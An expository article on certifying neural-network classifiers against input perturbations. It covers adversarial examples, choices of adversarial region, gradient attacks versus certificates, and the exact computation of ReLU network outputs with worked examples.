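# Certifying predictors against input perturbations with adversarial regions and outer approximations

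## Adversarial examples and the region around a data point

Robustness certification is a branch of machine learning that aims to prove that a trained predictor gives the right answer even when its input is slightly changed. Each proof covers one input, such as a photograph, and every version of it that can be produced by a specified set of small changes, which might come from noise or an attacker. The subject grew out of a finding, published in 2013, that changes too small to see can make an image classifier mislabel an image it had labelled correctly. Most of its mathematics comes from optimisation.

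### Scores, margins and losses

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, given as a list of numbers, to one of a fixed list of classes. Much of this research uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. An MNIST input x is an image of 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and the classes are the digits 0 to 9. Most classifiers compute a score, or logit, for each class and return the class with the highest score. A margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival, so the classification is correct when every margin is positive. If an image of a 3 scores 5.1 for "3", 4.3 for "8" and less for the other digits, its smallest margin is 0.8.

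A neural network computes its scores in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and adds a constant to each result. Every layer except the last then applies a simple nonlinear function, usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer's outputs are the scores. The weights and constants, together written θ, come from training. The designer picks a loss L(θ, x, y) that is small when the scores favour the correct label y and large when they don't, and an algorithm adjusts θ step by step to lower the sum of the losses over a set of labelled examples.

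That sum involves only the training examples. Researchers had mostly assumed that a model would still favour the correct class within some small radius of a training input. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) stated this assumption explicitly and showed that it fails. For a given image, they searched for the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that moves the classifier to a chosen wrong class while keeping every pixel in its legal range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used an approximate optimiser. On every network they studied, and for every sample, they found a misclassified image that people could hardly tell from the original. They named these images adversarial examples.

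Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced the training-set accuracy of one of their small MNIST networks, with two hidden layers of 100 units, to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images. A tester who adds random noise to each image a few thousand times may therefore find no errors in a classifier that an attacker can defeat on every image.

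### The adversarial region

To prove that a classifier has no adversarial examples, one must first specify which inputs count as perturbed versions of a data point. The standard approach is to assign each data point x a set B(x), its adversarial region, that contains all of these inputs. An adversarial example for x is a member of B(x) that the classifier puts in the wrong class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the choice of this set as the first step towards any guarantee, because it defines what the attacker may do.

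The most common region is a ball, the set of all inputs within a distance ε, the radius, of x. In the ℓ∞ ball, each pixel may change by at most ε, and all of them may change at once. In the ℓ2 ball, the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, may be at most ε. For the same ε, the ℓ∞ ball therefore allows much larger total changes. For example, an MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the corners of an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 around it are at a Euclidean distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, which is 28 times the radius of the corresponding ℓ2 ball.

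Using such a region means assuming that every point in it should have the same label as x. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justify the ℓ∞ ball by the precision of the data. An ordinary digital image stores 8 bits per pixel and so discards any difference below 1/255 of the brightness range, and a classifier should not react to differences that small. They used a much larger ε of 0.25 for MNIST, arguing that each pixel essentially records ink or no ink and that people can still read the altered digits. Balls are convenient, but rotations or changes of wording require regions of other shapes.

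### The linear case, worked in full

For one kind of predictor the whole question has an exact answer on a single line. Suppose each class score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, with no ReLU anywhere. The margin over a given rival is the difference of two such sums, and hence itself a weighted sum,

m(x) = w · x + b,

where w holds the weights of the correct class minus those of the rival. A perturbation δ changes the margin by w · δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …, and inside the ℓ∞ ball each δᵢ can take any value between −ε and ε independently of the rest. An attacker who wants the margin as low as possible can therefore treat the terms one at a time. The lowest value of wᵢδᵢ is −ε|wᵢ|, which the attacker gets by moving pixel i a distance ε against the sign of its weight. Adding up,

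smallest margin over the ball = m(x) − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …) = m(x) − ε‖w‖₁.

Here ‖w‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm of w, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. If the right-hand side is positive for every rival class, the model misclassifies no input in the ball, and the formula is a certificate. If it is negative for some rival, the perturbation just described is a counterexample.

A linear classifier with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and bias b = −0.5 has margin 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.8 at the input x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.8). Changing each coordinate by at most ε can reduce the margin by at most ε‖w‖₁ = 3.5ε. At ε = 0.1, the smallest margin is 0.8 − 0.35 = 0.45, so the prediction holds throughout the ball. At ε = 0.25, the smallest margin is 0.8 − 0.875 = −0.075, which occurs at (0.35, 0.55, 0.55), so the classifier gets that input wrong.

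The ℓ1 norm appears because the perturbations lie in an ℓ∞ ball, and a different ball gives a different norm. For any norm, the dual norm of w is the largest value that w · δ can reach when δ has length at most 1. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, as shown above. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, since w · δ is then largest when δ points along w. For the ℓ1 ball, where the absolute changes may add up to at most ε, the attacker does best to change only the input with the largest absolute weight, so the dual norm is the largest |wᵢ|. In each case the smallest margin is m(x) minus ε times the dual norm of w. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) states the same fact as the distance from x to the decision boundary of a two-class linear classifier, which is |w · x + b| divided by the dual norm of w. The values for the three-input example are given below.

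| Region | Dual norm of w | Smallest margin at ε = 0.1 | Smallest margin at ε = 0.25 | Radius at which it reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ ball | 3.5 | 0.45 | −0.075 | 0.229 |
| ℓ2 ball | 2.29 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.349 |
| ℓ1 ball | 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.400 |

The effect is modest with three inputs but large with 784. If every weight has size 0.05, then ‖w‖₁ is 39.2 and an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.1 can lower the margin by 3.92. Randomly moving each pixel up or down by 0.1 typically shifts the margin by only about 0.14, because most of the contributions cancel. The chosen perturbation is twenty-eight times as effective, though it moves no pixel further. Goodfellow and colleagues argued from this arithmetic that adversarial examples require only many inputs and a predictor that behaves roughly linearly, not exotic nonlinearity. They trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST,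 and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% under the worst perturbation at ε = 0.25. No other perturbation in the ball lowers a linear model's margin more, so 99% is the true robust error.

### Training against the worst case

Once each example has a region, training can aim at the region instead of the point. Ordinary training minimises the sum of L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) over the examples. The robust version is

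minimise over θ: Σᵢ max { L(θ, x′, yᵢ) : x′ in B(xᵢ) }.

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the worst member of the region for a fixed predictor, and the designer solves the outer minimization by choosing θ so that even this worst loss is small. Mądry and colleagues, who built their work around this formula (with an average over the data distribution in place of the sum), point out that a low value amounts to a guarantee. With the usual cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, a worst loss over B(x) below log 2 (about 0.69) means that the correct class has more than half the probability everywhere in the region, so no member of it is an adversarial example.

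They trace problems of this min-max form back to the statistician Abraham Wald. Such problems are now studied in robust optimisation, where part of a problem's data is known only to lie in some bounded set, and the solver plans for the worst member of that set. Several groups had applied the idea to linear classifiers before deep networks became dominant. The best-known analysis is by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*. A support vector machine is, in its basic form, a linear classifier trained on the hinge loss max(1 − m, 0), which falls to zero once the margin m reaches 1, plus a penalty on the size of w that discourages overfitting. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor proved that if an adversary has a single budget c to divide among all the training points, and no linear classifier separates the two classes perfectly, then minimising the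 worst total hinge loss is the same problem as minimising the ordinary hinge loss plus c times the dual norm of w. This is because some point is always on the wrong side, its loss rises by as much as its margin falls, and the adversary can do no better than to use the whole budget on that point.

Xu and colleagues' adversary differs from the one in the formula above, which gives every point a full region of its own. They knew that version from earlier work and thought it too pessimistic, because it lets every sample suffer its worst disturbance at the same time. This objection is fair when modelling noise in a training set. It is much weaker in certification, which considers one input at a time, because the amount an attacker can alter one picture doesn't depend on changes to others.

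The two versions also train differently. With a region per point, the penalty is inside each example's loss. For an ℓ∞ ball, the hinge loss becomes max(1 − m + ε‖w‖₁, 0), which is still zero when the margin m is large enough, whereas a penalty added outside the loss applies at any margin. Goodfellow and colleagues observed the same contrast with logistic regression, where the worst-case loss is log(1 + exp(−m + ε‖w‖₁)), and then on a small nonlinear network. Training that network on perturbed images at ε = 0.25 worked well, while an outside ℓ1 penalty on the first layer, with a coefficient of only 0.0025, kept training error above 5%.

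### Attacks and certificates

For a network with ReLUs, the inner maximum has no such formula, and the obvious alternative is to search for it. The fast gradient sign method, due to Goodfellow and colleagues, treats the loss as linear near x and takes the step that would increase it most under that approximation. It adds ε to each pixel where the loss's gradient is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of the same kind and returns to the region whenever a step leaves it. Each method produces a specific input, and running the network on that input shows whether the attack worked. On a nonlinear MNIST network with ordinary training, the single-step attack succeeded on 89.4% of images at ε = 0.25. After training on such attacks, the success rate fell to 17.9%.

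A successful attack proves that a predictor is not robust at a data point, since anyone can check the counterexample, but a failed attack does not prove that it is robust. An attack finds a lower bound on the maximum loss inside the region, whereas a proof of robustness needs an upper bound. The share of test points that survive a set of attacks (the empirical robust accuracy) is therefore at least the share that is truly robust, and the share with a certificate (the certified accuracy) is at most the truly robust share.

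Mądry and colleagues gathered about the best evidence that search alone can offer. They restarted projected gradient descent from 100,000 random positions in the region around individual images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. Their MNIST network kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they ran. They conceded that there might be isolated points with a much higher loss that such a search would not find.

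A search can also fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Multiplying w and b in the three-input example by 1,000 leaves every prediction unchanged, so the adversarial example at ε = 0.25 still exists. The margin at x is now 800, however, and the gradient of the logistic loss contains a factor of about e⁻⁸⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero in standard double precision. With a zero gradient, the fast gradient sign method returns x unchanged, and a careless tester would report that the classifier is robust. The formula for the smallest margin still gives a negative value, 800 − 875 = −75, which correctly shows that an adversarial example exists. Zhao lists masked gradients like this one, badly conditioned searches and weak attacks among the reasons a model can look robust when it is not.

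Published defences have repeatedly failed, a pattern that *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) describes as a virtual arms race. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first; Carlini and Wagner broke it in 2017. Lu and colleagues argued in 2017 that adversarial images would not survive realistic changes of angle and distance, but within the year Athalye and Sutskever had made some that did. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues defeated defences that worked by obscuring the gradient. Keeping the network secret did not help much either, because attackers could train a substitute and build adversarial examples against it. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that examples built against one network often fool another with a different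 design or training data.

This shows that months or even years of failed attacks are weak evidence that a defence is strong, though it doesn't prove that every unbroken defence is weak. Wong and Kolter concluded that a defence needs a guarantee that holds even when the attacker knows every weight. A certificate is such a guarantee. It covers every input in B(x), however an attacker finds it, including by methods not yet invented. An input just outside B(x) may still fool the classifier. Failure to certify a point does not prove that an adversarial example exists, unless the method computes the smallest margin exactly, as the linear formula does. For deep networks, practical methods mostly compute a lower bound on the smallest margin, sometimes far below it, so a negative bound leaves the point undecided.

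## Choosing which inputs the region contains

How useful a certificate is depends on which inputs its region contains. The region may leave out changes that a real attacker or a moving camera makes. It may also include inputs whose correct label differs from that of x, and the certificate then guarantees wrong answers on them. Designers have to guard against both errors when they choose the region's shape and size. Some shapes are also too hard for certification programs to handle directly, so designers enclose the region in a simpler one before analyzing the network.

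### Norm balls and common radii

In an ℓ∞ ball, the pixels vary independently, which suits both bounded sensor noise and an attacker who edits an image file. But most physical changes affect many pixels together. For example, a passing cloud darkens the whole picture, and turning the camera shifts every edge the same way.

For colour images, researchers usually write ε as a fraction of 255, the highest red, green or blue value that an ordinary image file can store for a pixel. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between certification programs. The contest's benchmarks include radii of 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, which has 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, and 1/255 for TinyImageNet, which has 64×64 photographs in 200 classes. At 2/255, a value of 128 can become anything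 from 126 to 130, which people do not notice. At 8/255, it can range from 120 to 136, a change of about 3% of the full scale in either direction. That is still hard to see in a busy photograph, but it can look like faint grain in a flat area such as a clear sky.

Choosing a radius is easier when the inputs are a few physical measurements. One of the competition's benchmarks, from Collins Aerospace, uses networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. Its robustness tests change 2 to 16 readings by 5% to 40%. An engineer who knows the sensors can say whether an error of that size is realistic, but nobody has comparable knowledge about the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph.

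### Patches, lighting and rotation

Suppose someone puts on glasses with a printed pattern before facing a face-recognition camera. The pattern changes a small group of pixels by almost the full brightness range and leaves the rest unchanged. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 does not contain the resulting image, so a certificate for that ball does not guarantee the prediction on it.

A patch region fits this attacker better. It lets every pixel in a small square take any legal value, wherever the square lies. A 5×5 patch has 28 × 28 = 784 possible positions in a 32×32 image, so the region is a union of 784 boxes, each with 75 free colour values, and a program can certify the boxes one at a time. The designer still has to guess the largest patch an attacker will use. Fixing the position weakens the guarantee. In one benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, some regions allow a change to only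 one randomly chosen pixel of a large photograph. A proof for such a region gives no assurance against an attacker who changes a different pixel.

Changes that affect many pixels together need a shape that links the pixels. Kopetzki and Günnemann (2020), in *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models*, use zonotopes. A zonotope consists of a centre c and some vectors g₁, …, gₙ, called generators, and contains every point

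c + β₁g₁ + … + βₙgₙ, with each βⱼ between −1 and 1.

A box is the special case with one generator along each axis. A change in overall brightness needs only one generator, whose entries all equal ε. For a linear margin with weights w, an attacker can again minimize each term separately, so the smallest margin is m(c) − |w · g₁| − … − |w · gₙ|.

Whether a classifier is safe can depend on the shape of the region. The linear classifier of the previous section has w = (2, −1, 0.5) and margin 0.8 at x. Over the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.25, where the inputs can change independently, its smallest margin is −0.075, so its prediction can change. If all three inputs must change by the same amount, up to 0.25 in either direction, as when brightness changes, the smallest margin is 0.8 − 0.25 × |2 − 1 + 0.5| = 0.425, so the prediction stays the same.

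Rotation is harder to describe, because the pixels of a rotated image do not line up with the original grid. Software computes the new pixel values by interpolating between neighbours and rounding the result. Rotating an image by 10 degrees and then by 20 gives a slightly different result from rotating it once by 30, whereas two norm-bounded changes add up. In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) certify a range of rotation angles instead of a range of pixel values, and must bound the interpolation error separately. They present three defences, only one of which gives a guarantee for an individual image.

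### Camera motion

MetaRoom, another of the competition's benchmarks, concerns small movements of an indoor robot's camera. A program uses dense three-dimensional maps of rooms to compute the picture a camera would take from a nearby position. The networks sort 32×56 colour images into 20 classes. The perturbation is described by a single number, which is either how far the camera slides along one axis or how far it turns about another. The intended region is therefore a one-dimensional family of images in a space of 3 × 32 × 56 = 5,376 dimensions.

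Certification programs handle boxes much more easily than curves. MetaRoom therefore includes the lowest and highest value of each pixel over the camera's range. These bounds define a box that is an outer approximation of the inputs, since it contains all the real images and many that no camera position produces.

A box can contain images that never occur, and these can prevent a correct classifier from being certified. Suppose an image has two pixels, and a bright edge moves from the second to the first as the camera slides, so that x₁ = t and x₂ = 1 − t, with t running from 0 to 1. Each pixel takes every value between 0 and 1, so the box is the whole unit square. A classifier with margin x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 has a margin of exactly 0.5 on every real image, but its smallest margin over the square is −0.5, at the all-dark image (0, 0), which never occurs. The classifier is right at every camera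 position, but a program that works from the box cannot certify it, even if it computes the smallest margin exactly.

A proof for the box also applies to the real images, provided the limits hold at every camera position in the range. Limits taken from a sample of positions could miss an extreme value between two of them.

The camera movements in MetaRoom are tiny. Ladner and colleagues give 0.00001 m and 0.00025 degrees as examples. If the camera's field of view is about 60 degrees, each of the 56 pixel columns covers about one degree, so a 0.00025-degree turn shifts the picture by roughly 1/4,000 of a pixel. A knock to a real robot would move its camera much further. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, a 2026 paper on controllers that turn camera images into robot movements, uses offsets of up to 1 degree and 1 mm on each of three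 axes, 4,000 times the angle and 100 times the distance. However, it draws the offsets at random, and its guarantee is probabilistic.

Better enclosures may allow larger movements. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) derives linear bounds from a formula that links the camera's pose to each pixel value. A homography maps one view of a flat surface to another. Bounds that are linear in the camera's position can keep some of the connection between pixels that a box discards. In the two-pixel example they would lose nothing, because t and 1 − t are already linear. The measured gain over earlier work is modest, with bounds up to 7% tighter and a speedup of up to 89%. In the case study, camera motion also exposed practical weaknesses in a runway classifier, a kind of failure that certificates for norm balls do not rule out.

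### Regions from a generative model

Some changes, such as differences in handwriting, have no convenient formula. For these, designers can learn the region from data by training a generative model, a network that turns a few numbers, called latent variables, into an image. One competition benchmark joins such a model to an MNIST classifier. The generator takes an unperturbed digit and a point in latent space and produces a sheared (slanted) version of the digit. The region is the set of images it produces from a ball in latent space. Another network computes the ball's centre for each digit, so the region varies from one digit to the next.

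Here the generator and the classifier form one larger network whose input region is a simple ball, so no box around images is needed. The combined network is deeper, however, which makes it harder to verify. The guarantee also depends on how faithful the generator is, since a slanted digit that it cannot produce lies outside the region even if an ordinary image editor could produce it. The same limit applies to a benchmark on aircraft taxiing, in which a generator replaces the camera. Its inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. A proof covers only runway scenes that the generator learned to produce, which may not include one with an unusual shadow.

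### Word substitutions and paraphrases

A norm ball does not define small changes to text, because every edit replaces one string of characters with another. The simplest region for text is defined by a list of permitted substitutes for each word. A twenty-word sentence with five substitutes per word gives 6²⁰, or about 3.7 quadrillion, possible sentences. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, describe how Jia and colleagues used word vectors to bound a classifier's output over all such combinations at once. Drawing one box around the vectors for each word and its substitutes gives a region that contains every permitted sentence.

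The weak point is the synonym list, which may leave valid synonyms out of the region or bring in wrongly labelled sentences by including words that change the meaning in context. For example, replacing "inexpensive" with "cheap" can turn praise into a complaint.

Rewording a whole sentence is harder, because nobody can list all the ways to say something. The safeNLP benchmark, which Casadio and three co-authors contributed to the competition, deals with this by sampling. One of its two datasets mixes questions about whether the user is talking to a robot with other sentences, and the other does the same with medical queries. For each robot question or medical query, software generates variants with typing errors, altered words or new phrasing. Sentence-BERT, a language model, converts each variant to an embedding, which in safeNLP is a list of 30 numbers intended to place sentences with similar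 meanings close together. The region is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the variants, and the task is to prove that a small classifier gives the right label throughout the box. The proof covers only this classifier and does not limit how much a sentence's embedding may change when someone rewords the sentence.

By construction, the box contains every variant that the software generated. To test how many other variants such boxes contain, Casadio and colleagues built similar boxes and generated new altered sentences (144,500 robot questions and 11,209 medical queries). They measured the share whose embeddings fell inside at least one box. They compared these boxes with fixed-size cubes around each original sentence and with one large box around the whole class, shrunk to exclude known sentences of the other class. They also recorded how many regions the program ERAN could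 certify for a network with ordinary training.

| Region | New robot questions inside | New medical queries inside | Robot regions certified | Medical regions certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 1.95% | 0.09% | 88.67% | 97.86% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 38.47% | 28.49% | 0.00% | 5.00% |
| Boxes around generated variants | 47.67% | 28.74% | 1.80% | 50.09% |
| One large box | 50.91% | 37.13% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

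The boxes around variants therefore missed more than half of the new robot questions and more than two thirds of the new medical queries. This is partly statistical. If seven sentences define a box and an eighth comes from the same source, the eighth has a one-in-four chance of being the lowest or highest in any given coordinate, and it falls outside the box if this happens in even one of the 30 coordinates. The measured coverage is also generous, because Casadio and colleagues counted a sentence as covered if it landed in any box, including one built around a different sentence, and the new sentences came from the same kinds of automatic rule as the old ones. Sentences that people reword freely may fall outside the boxes more often.

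A high certification rate can be misleading when the regions contain few new inputs. ERAN certified 97.86% of the smallest medical cubes, but together they contained only 10 of the 11,209 new queries. Casadio and colleagues call such results "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless" and recommend that researchers report the share of new sentences inside the regions alongside the share of regions certified.

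Most points in a box correspond to no sentence. Embeddings of real sentences are isolated points, and no procedure turns an arbitrary list of 30 numbers back into text. A box may therefore fail certification because of a point that matches no text a user could type. Tighter shapes reduce this problem. The tightest convex shape around the variants is their convex hull, but the computation needed to build it grows as pᵐᐟ² for p points in m dimensions, which is about 5 trillion for 7 points in 30 dimensions. Casadio and colleagues instead rotate their boxes to follow the directions in which the embeddings vary most. On a network trained for robustness, they used CORA, a program that also accepts zonotopes, and certified 55.73% of the medical regions as zonotopes and 29.10% as rotated boxes. Most of the strongest programs do not accept zonotopes, so boxes remain the usual choice.

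A box can also contain real sentences that belong to the other class. Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna, a chatbot, to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One answer was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about whether the speaker is a robot. If the box for the original question contains this sentence, a certificate for the box proves that the classifier mislabels it. How serious this is depends on what the classifier is used for. A filter that flags too many sentences as medical queries annoys its users, but one with a certified box of "safe" sentences could let a dangerous sentence through.

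### When the correct label changes inside the region

The same error can occur with images if the radius is too large. One way to check is to measure how close images with different labels come to each other, as Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) did for four collections in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, using the ℓ∞ distance. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains larger photographs from a subset of ImageNet's classes. The final column gives half the smallest distance, which is the radius at which the balls around the closest pair begin to touch.

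| Collection | Usual radius | Smallest distance between differently labelled training images | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

After Yang and colleagues excluded a handful of noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels, the smallest distances between classes are at least three times the usual radius. They proved that whenever classes are at least 2r apart, assigning each input to the nearest class gives a perfectly robust and accurate classifier. A perturbation of size r leaves an input within r of its own class and at least r from every other, so the right class remains at least as close as any other. Accuracy and robustness therefore do not conflict on these images for the radii in the table. The proof does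 not show whether existing training methods can find such a classifier.

Some radii in the literature exceed these limits, such as 0.4 on MNIST, where the limit is 0.369. Two groups have also tried to train CIFAR-10 classifiers to withstand changes of 32/255 (about 0.125), where the limit is 0.106. At such radii, the regions around at least two training images with different labels overlap, so no classifier can be correct throughout both regions.

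Classes are also not separated in every dataset. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) applies a similar test to 13 datasets. Eight were fully separated, but two were separated for only 68% and 79% of their examples, mostly because different cases had nearly identical recorded features. Distance can mislead even when classes are separated. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an example may lie closer to a member of another class than to the members of its own.

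A more serious limitation is that Yang and colleagues measured distances between images in the collections, which do not contain every image that a person could label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) searched for missing images that they called invariance adversarial examples. These are the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples: inputs inside the ball whose correct label differs from that of the original input, but for which the predictor gives the same answer.

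Their automated attack takes an MNIST digit and looks for the nearest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts of the other images. It then changes the original towards that image as far as the radius permits. They ran it on 100 test digits, and one researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. An attack counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a label other than the original.

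| Attack within the ℓ∞ ball | Share of digits whose label changed for people |
|---|---|
| Automated, ε = 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, ε = 0.3 | 26% |
| Automated, ε = 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, ε = 0.4 | 88% |

A perturbation of 0.4 is too large, probably because it can fade ink from 1 to 0.6 and darken blank paper from 0 to 0.4, which reduces the contrast between them from 1 to 0.2. It is also easily large enough to draw a new stroke.

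Tramèr and colleagues tested the altered digits on a classifier by Zhang and colleagues that had a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. The classifier kept the original label on 96% of the 100 automated examples, but it agreed with the human labels on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade examples. The proof behind the 87% correctly established that the classifier's answer was constant over each region, but for many of these regions a constant answer was wrong.

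A smaller radius makes this error rarer but leaves out more harmless changes, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that no radius avoids both problems. They replaced the goldfinch in one photograph with a pineapple, a change with a Euclidean length of 19. Random noise of the same length was imperceptible, so a ball around the original photograph contains either both altered versions or neither. They also proved that constructing a distance that always places images with the same label closer together than images with different labels is as hard as classifying the images, because such a distance would make it possible to label a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

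The best argument for norm balls is that they set a minimum requirement. Changing each pixel of a photograph by at most 2/255 practically never changes its correct label, so a classifier that fails inside that ball is not robust by any reasonable definition. Membership is also easy to check by subtracting one image from the other and comparing the largest absolute difference with ε. By contrast, deciding whether a paraphrase keeps its meaning takes human judgement, and people may disagree.

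This defence works only for small radii. For colour photographs, it may start to fail not far above the usual values. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a change of 16/255 made a picture of a cat look like a shower-curtain print, and other work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images. 25/255 is about 0.098, which is below the limit of 0.106 in the table of distances, so a radius can pass the separation test and still be too large.

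## Why the exact set of outputs is hard to compute

Once the designer chooses an adversarial region, the certifier must work out which outputs the predictor gives for inputs in that region. The formula for linear predictors does not extend to ReLU networks because, although these networks are piecewise linear, they can have an enormous number of pieces.

### Activation patterns

A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative. An activation pattern lists which ReLUs in the network are active. Under a fixed pattern, each ReLU is either the identity or the constant zero, so every output of the network is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The inputs that produce the pattern satisfy one linear inequality per ReLU, so within a box they form a polytope, a shape with flat faces. The network is linear on this polytope and maps it to another polytope.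 The reachable set is a union of these output polytopes, one for each pattern that occurs in the region.

This union is often not convex, meaning it can contain two points without containing the whole line segment between them. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and outputs the pair (max(x, 0), max(−x, 0)). Its reachable set is two line segments that meet at a right angle. The set contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their midpoint (0.5, 0.5).

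Some ReLUs behave the same way over the whole region. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang et al., 2018) sorts ReLUs by a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each ReLU's input. A ReLU is always active if l ≥ 0, always inactive if u ≤ 0, and unstable if l < 0 < u. With n unstable ReLUs, there are up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive ReLUs, which is 1,024 for n = 10 and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for n = 300.

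Many of these patterns may never occur. For example, if one ReLU receives x and another receives x − 1, no input activates only the second. The number of patterns that can occur also depends on the number of inputs. With two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs, each ReLU switches along a straight line, and 100 lines cut the plane into at most 5,051 pieces. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a general upper limit of the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) pieces for d inputs and ℓ − 1 hidden layers of at most n neurons. For five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, this is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹, which is far below 2³⁰⁰ but still too many to enumerate.

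### A network with two unstable ReLUs

Take two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and let

a₁ = x₁ + x₂, a₂ = x₁ − x₂,

margin = c − max(a₁, 0) − max(a₂, 0),

where c is a constant. Both a₁ and a₂ range from −2 to 2, so both ReLUs are unstable and there are four patterns to check.

| ReLU on a₁ | ReLU on a₂ | Inputs with this pattern | Sum of the two ReLU outputs | Largest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
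| active | active | x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ ≥ −x₂ | 2x₁ | 2 |
| active | inactive | x₂ ≥ x₁ and x₂ ≥ −x₁ | x₁ + x₂ | 2, at (1, 1) |
| inactive | active | −x₂ ≥ x₁ and −x₂ ≥ −x₁ | x₁ − x₂ | 2, at (1, −1) |
| inactive | inactive | −x₁ ≥ x₂ and −x₁ ≥ −x₂ | 0 | 0 |

The ReLU outputs therefore add up to at most 2, and the smallest margin is exactly c − 2. The prediction is right on the whole region if and only if c is greater than 2. The margin is smallest at every input with x₁ = 1. At (1, 0.3), for example, the ReLU outputs are 1.3 and 0.7, which add up to 2.

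Each ReLU can output 2, but they can't both do so at once, because raising x₂ lowers a₂ by as much as it raises a₁. The reachable pairs of outputs form the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). A method that bounds the two ReLUs separately ignores this dependence and allows their outputs to sum to 4.

The same procedure works for any ReLU network. Finding the smallest margin under one pattern means minimising a linear function subject to linear inequalities. This is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The exact answer is the smallest result over all the patterns, so the computing time depends on the number of patterns.

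### The mixed-integer encoding

Instead of listing the patterns, a certifier can leave the choice among them to a solver for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give an encoding that uses one binary variable z for each unstable ReLU. If the ReLU has input a, with bounds l and u, and output h, the constraints are

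h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ u·z, h ≤ a − l(1 − z), z = 0 or 1.

Setting z = 1 turns the last inequality into h ≤ a. Together with h ≥ a, this gives h = a, and since h ≥ 0, a must be non-negative, so the ReLU is active. Setting z = 0 gives h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and since h ≥ a, a must be at most zero. A stable ReLU needs no binary variable, because the certifier can write h = a or h = 0 directly.

For the two-input network, l = −2 and u = 2 for both ReLUs. The solver minimises c − h₁ − h₂ subject to the limits on x₁ and x₂, the equations for a₁ and a₂, and the constraints above for each ReLU. The four settings of (z₁, z₂) reproduce the four rows of the table, and the minimum is again c − 2. The encoding also covers layers that take the larger of two numbers, because max(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂ (Bollig, 2026, *Verification of Neural Networks*, lecture notes).

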